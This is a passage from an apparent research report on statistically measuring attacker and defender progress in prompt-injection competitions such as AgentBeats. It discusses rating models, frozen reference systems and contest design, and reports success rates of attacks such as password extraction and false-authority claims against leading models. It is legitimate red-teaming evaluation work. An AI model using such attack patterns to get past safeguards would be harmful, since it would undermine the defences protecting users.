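Ozment and Schechter could track flaws in the same code from version to version, but AI developers often replace or retrain the whole model, which leaves no original part to track. Patching one attack may also leave many similar attacks working. The 67 building blocks in FAR.AI's toolkit alone allow more than 100 million combinations.

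A developer could still learn something about attackers' effort by keeping an old model and its safeguards available, unchanged, and paying the same rewards for reports against it. If reports of new weaknesses in the old model fell as fast as reports about its successors, better defences could not explain the fall. Attackers might have lost interest, or used up the weaknesses they knew how to find.

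## Estimating attacker and defender strength together

An old model that stays unchanged and open to attack gives researchers a fixed point for measuring attackers. They can use such fixed points across a whole competition by applying the rating methods used for chess players and exam candidates. These methods would estimate the strength of every attacker and defender at the same time, from the results of all the pairings.

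The calculation uses the odds of success, which are successes divided by failures. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is 0 when attacks succeed half the time, −1 when they succeed 26.9 per cent of the time and +1 at 73.1 per cent. If p is the chance that attacker i beats defender j in scenario k, then

$$\ln\frac{p_{ijk}}{1-p_{ijk}} = a_i - d_j + e_k$$

Here, a is the attacker's strength, d is the defender's strength, and e is how easy the scenario is for attackers. A computer finds the values that make the observed results most likely.

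Without the last term, this is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve on a different scale. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converts one unit of log-odds to about 174 Elo points. In sport, the last term usually stands for home advantage, as in *Selection of LLM Fine-Tuning Data based on Orthogonal Rules* (2024).

Item response theory applies the same idea to exams, with candidates in place of attackers and questions in place of defenders. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science*, psychologists developed it to separate a candidate's ability from the test's difficulty. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) applies the theory to AI benchmarks, using a version that also gives each question a discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a right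 answer rises with ability.

### Adjusting for opponents and scenarios

A competition that cannot run every pairing has to adjust for the strength of each team's opponents. In March and April 2026, the computing company Lambda and the University of California, Berkeley, ran such a competition on prompt injection, called AgentBeats Security Arena. Its 22 teams built attackers and defenders on the same open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and could submit new versions between the 48 rounds. According to Lambda's *Keeping 100k battles of untrusted agent code in their lane*, every attacker met the ten top-ranked defenders, and every defender met the ten top-ranked attackers. A defender in the top ten therefore met every attacker, while one ranked 15th met only the top ten.

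Suppose ten attackers have strength 1, twelve have strength 0, and two defenders each have strength 1. One defender meets only the ten stronger attackers, and 50 per cent of their attacks succeed. The other meets all 22, and 37 per cent succeed. The second defender looks better on raw success rates, but the equation gives both the same strength because it accounts for the strength of their attackers.

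Real attackers differ by at least this much. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a paper by the organisers of AgentBeats, also reports battles between three leading models, each playing both attacker and defender. Every pairing fought 105 battles across the same 21 scenarios. The attacker got up to 15 tries in each battle, but each battle counts here as one attempt.

| Attacker | Against Claude Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro | Overall |
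|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.4% |

With the same defenders and scenarios, replacing GPT-5.4 with Opus 4.6 as the attacker triples the success rate. Opus is about 1.3 units stronger on the log-odds scale. Part of that difference may reflect willingness, since models sometimes refuse to write attacks and the equation doesn't separate refusal from inability.

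### Linking one round to the next

Only differences between strengths affect the predictions. Adding 1 to the strength of every attacker and defender leaves the predictions unchanged, so the analyst has to choose where zero lies. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) gives the two usual choices, which are to fix the strength of one reference item or to make all the strengths add up to zero.

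The choice of zero is harmless within a round but matters a great deal when comparing rounds, because each round has its own zero. Suppose attackers at 0 succeed 26.9 per cent of the time against defenders at 1. If both sides then improve by one unit, attackers at 1 meet defenders at 2 and again succeed 26.9 per cent of the time. No analysis of these two results can distinguish this from two rounds in which neither side improved.

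A frozen reference solves the problem by carrying one known strength from the first round into the second.

| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Current attackers against current defenders | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Current attackers against a frozen defender at 1 | 26.9% | 50.0% |
| Frozen attackers at 0 against current defenders | 26.9% | 11.9% |

The attackers' success against the frozen defender rises to 50 per cent, so they have gained one unit. Their success against the current defenders has not changed, so those defenders must have gained one unit too. The current defenders' results against the frozen attackers show the same one-unit gain.

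Exam boards do this by putting some of the same questions in two years' papers. If the new candidates do better on the shared questions, they are probably stronger, and the board can allow for that when it judges how hard the other questions were. Many school tests use common scales. Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 2 Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement*, which documents a set of US school tests, describes putting interim and summative results on one scale so that pupils' scores do not depend on which questions they got.

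A frozen defender can stop working as a link, just as a shared question does if it leaks. Attackers who have practised on it will do better against it without having become better attackers in general. This overstates their gain, and also the current defenders' gain, which is calculated from it. The testing procedure also has to stay the same. Takayama and Shimizu linked two leaderboards through the models that appeared on both, and found systematic shifts in measured ability between the two testing procedures.

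Ratings drift without a fixed reference. Suppose four defenders have strengths that average zero, and a newcomer with strength −2.5 joins. If the analyst resets the average to zero, the four original defenders each rise by 0.5, although none of them has changed. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates language models on games, avoids this by fixing the average of a group of unchanged baseline models, so newcomers cannot move the scale.

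Most AI security contests lack such a group. Gray Swan's contest on indirect prompt injection had run six times by August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*. The organisers planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each contest, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). This provides no link between contests unless they also enter an old model or reuse some scenarios.

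A returning team can change between tournaments, so it is not a fixed reference either. *RedTWIZ* (2025), by the attacking team from NOVA University Lisbon, gives that team's scores in Amazon's three tournaments as 27.83, 34.93 and 12.29. The last drop may not be due only to better defences, because the team had also refined its attacks and added a new planner before the third tournament, and either change could have made its program worse. If it had also entered its second-tournament program unchanged, the difference between that program's two scores would have measured the defenders' progress against it.

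### Five teams or 5,000 conversations

Even a well-linked estimate needs a margin of error, and the margin depends on what counts as an independent observation. In Amazon's competition, the mean defence success rate rose from 67.3 per cent in the second tournament to 73.2 in the third. If all 5,000 conversations in each tournament were independent, the standard error of this rise, roughly the size of change that chance alone would typically produce, would be

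$$\sqrt{\frac{0.673 \times 0.327}{5000}+\frac{0.732 \times 0.268}{5000}} \approx 0.009$$

or 0.9 percentage points. The rise is more than six times as large, which looks decisive.

But the conversations came from only five defending teams, and a team's conversations resemble one another because the same assistant produced them all. The teams' rates ranged from 41.7 to 86.6 per cent in the second tournament and from 49.2 to 85.4 in the third, with standard deviations of 17.2 and 14.3 points. If the five teams are the sample, and nobody can match them across tournaments, the standard error is

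$$\sqrt{\frac{17.2^2}{5}+\frac{14.3^2}{5}} \approx 10 \text{ points}$$

The 6-point rise is now well within what chance could produce. Its 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of about 29.

Both calculations are correct, but for different questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population those questions represent. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, points out that two models may differ significantly by the first measure but not by the second. Similarly, 0.9 points is the right standard error for how these particular assistants did against these particular attackers, but 10 points is closer to the right figure for a claim about what happens when teams in general rebuild their defences.

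Longer tournaments would barely reduce the uncertainty. Each team's rate is already estimated from 1,000 conversations, which is enough to measure it to within a point or two, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between teams. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 56 defending teams per tournament.

Matching the teams could help much more, because subtracting each team's earlier rate from its later one removes any lasting difference between teams. The benefit depends on which team was which. The standard error would be 2.1 points if the five teams kept the same order from best to worst, and 13.5 points if the order reversed completely. With the same order, the rise would just pass the usual test of statistical significance. Outsiders can work out a little of the matching. Carnegie Mellon's paper, *purpl3pwn3rs secure and useful models are reasonable*, reports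 a defence success rate of 86.7 per cent and a utility of 97.5 per cent in the second tournament, figures that fit only one row of Amazon's table.

The attackers are a small sample too. Treating the five attacking teams as the sample gives a standard error of 8.5 points. It is this large mostly because one attacker did much better than the rest in the third tournament. Treating both attackers and defenders as samples gives a standard error of about 13 points.

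Statisticians have two standard ways to build this into an analysis. One is a clustered estimate, which keeps the simple averages but calculates their uncertainty from whole teams, for example by repeatedly drawing teams at random with replacement and recalculating the result. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, so *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which clusters its results by team of AI agents, adds a small-sample correction.

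A mixed-effects model extends the equation at the start of this section. It treats the strengths of attackers, defenders and scenarios as draws from bell curves, and estimates the width of each curve along with the change between rounds. The model pulls the rating of an attacker with few results toward the average, because an extreme score from little data is probably partly luck. In *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, these models gave more stable estimates than resampling whole clusters, while methods that ignored the grouping could produce spurious differences. However, five teams are too few to estimate the width of a bell curve precisely. Without frozen references, the model also can't separate better defenders from weaker attackers.

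### When one scale is not enough

The equation describes each defender's strength with one number, so if defender X is stronger than defender Y, it should be stronger by the same log-odds against every attacker and in every scenario. This assumption can work as a first approximation. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that more capable attackers succeeded more often on average.

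The assumption fails badly in two of the AgentBeats scenarios. In one, the defender must keep an earlier user's password secret, and in the other, it must reject a weak conference paper despite false claims of authority. Jain and colleagues noticed a reversal in their first results and retested it with 60 battles per defender, always using Opus 4.6 as the attacker.

| Attack success rate | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
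|---|---|---|---|
| Password | 63.3% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Conference paper | 0% | 1.7% | 78.3% |

Opus is far weaker than Gemini in the first scenario and far stronger in the second. The scenario term cannot account for this because it adjusts a scenario's difficulty equally for every defender. An overall rating would therefore depend on the mix of scenarios. Gemini would be rated stronger if more than about 64 per cent of the battles used the password scenario, and otherwise Opus would.

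An improvement to a defence can be just as uneven across scenarios. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. With the attacker, the six scenarios and the scoring held fixed, the attack success rate fell from 40.7 to 25.9 per cent. This fall directly measures defender adaptation. In the two scenarios that involved false authority, successful attacks fell from 23 in 90 battles to none, but in the password scenario they stayed at 18 in 45. A single strength gain of about 0.7 units would not describe either result.

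How attackers and defenders rank can also depend on whom they face. One phase's attacks were harder for Microsoft's text classifier, while the other phase's were harder for its TaskTracker. Evolving robots can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In Amazon's third tournament, the best attacker did better against the second-ranked defender than against the third-ranked one, while three of the other four attackers did better against the third-ranked defender.

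Analysts can measure how serious the problem is by splitting the variation in results into a part due to overall strength and a part due to particular combinations. *GENSTRAT* (2026) did this for language models playing strategic games. Variation from particular combinations of model and game was about a third as large as variation in overall strength, and about two-thirds as large without one very weak model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits similar terms to results from 54 models and warns that such combinations can change rankings even when the models' average strengths stay the same.

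Frozen references on both sides can also help to reveal specific resistance. In the invented example, the frozen defender and the frozen attackers both implied that the defenders had gained one unit. If the frozen attackers' success had instead fallen to 5 per cent, the implied gain against them would have been 1.9 units. The defenders would then have improved almost twice as much against the old attackers as against the new ones, which would suggest specific resistance. In that case, the organisers should report two gains, or a separate rating for each type of attack.

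### A competition that could measure adaptation

A competition built to measure defender adaptation would run four kinds of match in every round after the first.

| | Frozen defenders | Rebuilt defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen attackers | Should give the same result every time | Measures the defenders' gain against known attackers |
| New adaptive attackers | Measures the change in the attackers | Measures the current contest |

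The top-left match does not measure progress, but it is an easy check on the scoring and the set-up. If its rate moves by more than chance would explain, one of them has changed.

The frozen attackers should be working programs, because recorded attacks transfer poorly between models. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences, the sequences worked again in 67 per cent of trials on the model they had beaten but in only 12 per cent on the other two. *ACEA* (2026) comes closer to the design by running one fixed attacking program against four defences on four targets, but its researchers had to work out from request logs afterwards which models the targets had been. Organisers should therefore record every version, and they should keep their own copies of the reference systems because a company can change the model behind an online service without notice. The AgentBeats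 organisers supplied a baseline attacker and a baseline defender. If these stayed unchanged over the 48 rounds, the competition's released records may already be enough to estimate how much each side improved.

Defenders will become familiar with frozen attackers and learn to stop them, so each round also needs new attackers. These should have the same study time, number of tries and computing budget against each of the old and new defenders. AgentBeats capped each side at four model calls per response. The number of tries matters just as much. In the contest between the three leading models, attackers succeeded on their first try in 0.3 per cent of battles and within 15 tries in 11.4 per cent. Attackers also need to see how the defender responded. In a separate test with 15 tries per battle, they won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and none when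 they couldn't.

Scenarios that neither side has seen in advance show whether either has merely adapted to the known ones. AgentBeats used ten public scenarios for its 48 rounds and 21 hidden ones for the final scoring. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports that two teams moved at least 13 places between the two rankings, one up and one down. The team that fell had built an attacker that recognised the type of scenario and chose a specialised attack for it, while the team that rose had used general methods. Some hidden scenarios should stay hidden after the round so that organisers can reuse them to link results across rounds.

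In the final scoring, nearly every AgentBeats attacker faced every defender from another team twice in each of the 21 scenarios. When running every match is too expensive, organisers should assign opponents and scenarios at random. Attackers who choose their own targets, as they did in Microsoft's and Gray Swan's contests, may pick those they expect to beat or those with the largest prize. The rating equation can correct for these choices only as far as its assumptions hold.

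Scoring also has to stay the same. Jain and colleagues rescored their contest between leading models with a broader rule that searched the whole response for forbidden content. The success rate against Opus 4.6 rose from 7.9 to 15.2 per cent, but against GPT-5.4 only from 9.5 to 10.8, which reversed their ranking. Choosing a different automated judge can have a similar effect. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on the same responses and found that they differed substantially in how often they agreed with people. If organisers find a flaw in their rule, they should correct it and rescore the earlier rounds, so they need to save every response.

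The design also needs a utility check, as Amazon's tournaments had, so that no defender can win by refusing everything. AgentBeats tested each new defender on harmless tasks and replaced any that failed with the team's last version that had passed. The median team passed 96.6 per cent of these tasks at the first attempt. A team's success on harmless tasks had almost no correlation with its resistance to attack, so over-refusal probably does not explain why some defenders did better than others.

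Finally, before the first round, organisers should publish the main comparison, the unit of uncertainty and the rules for excluding data. Exclusion rules can change the results. Lambda describes a crash as a forfeit that earned the opponent nothing, but the recorded results of the final scoring counted 838 defender crashes as successful attacks. Including those battles widened the gap between the best and worst defenders from 26.5 to 44.7 points.
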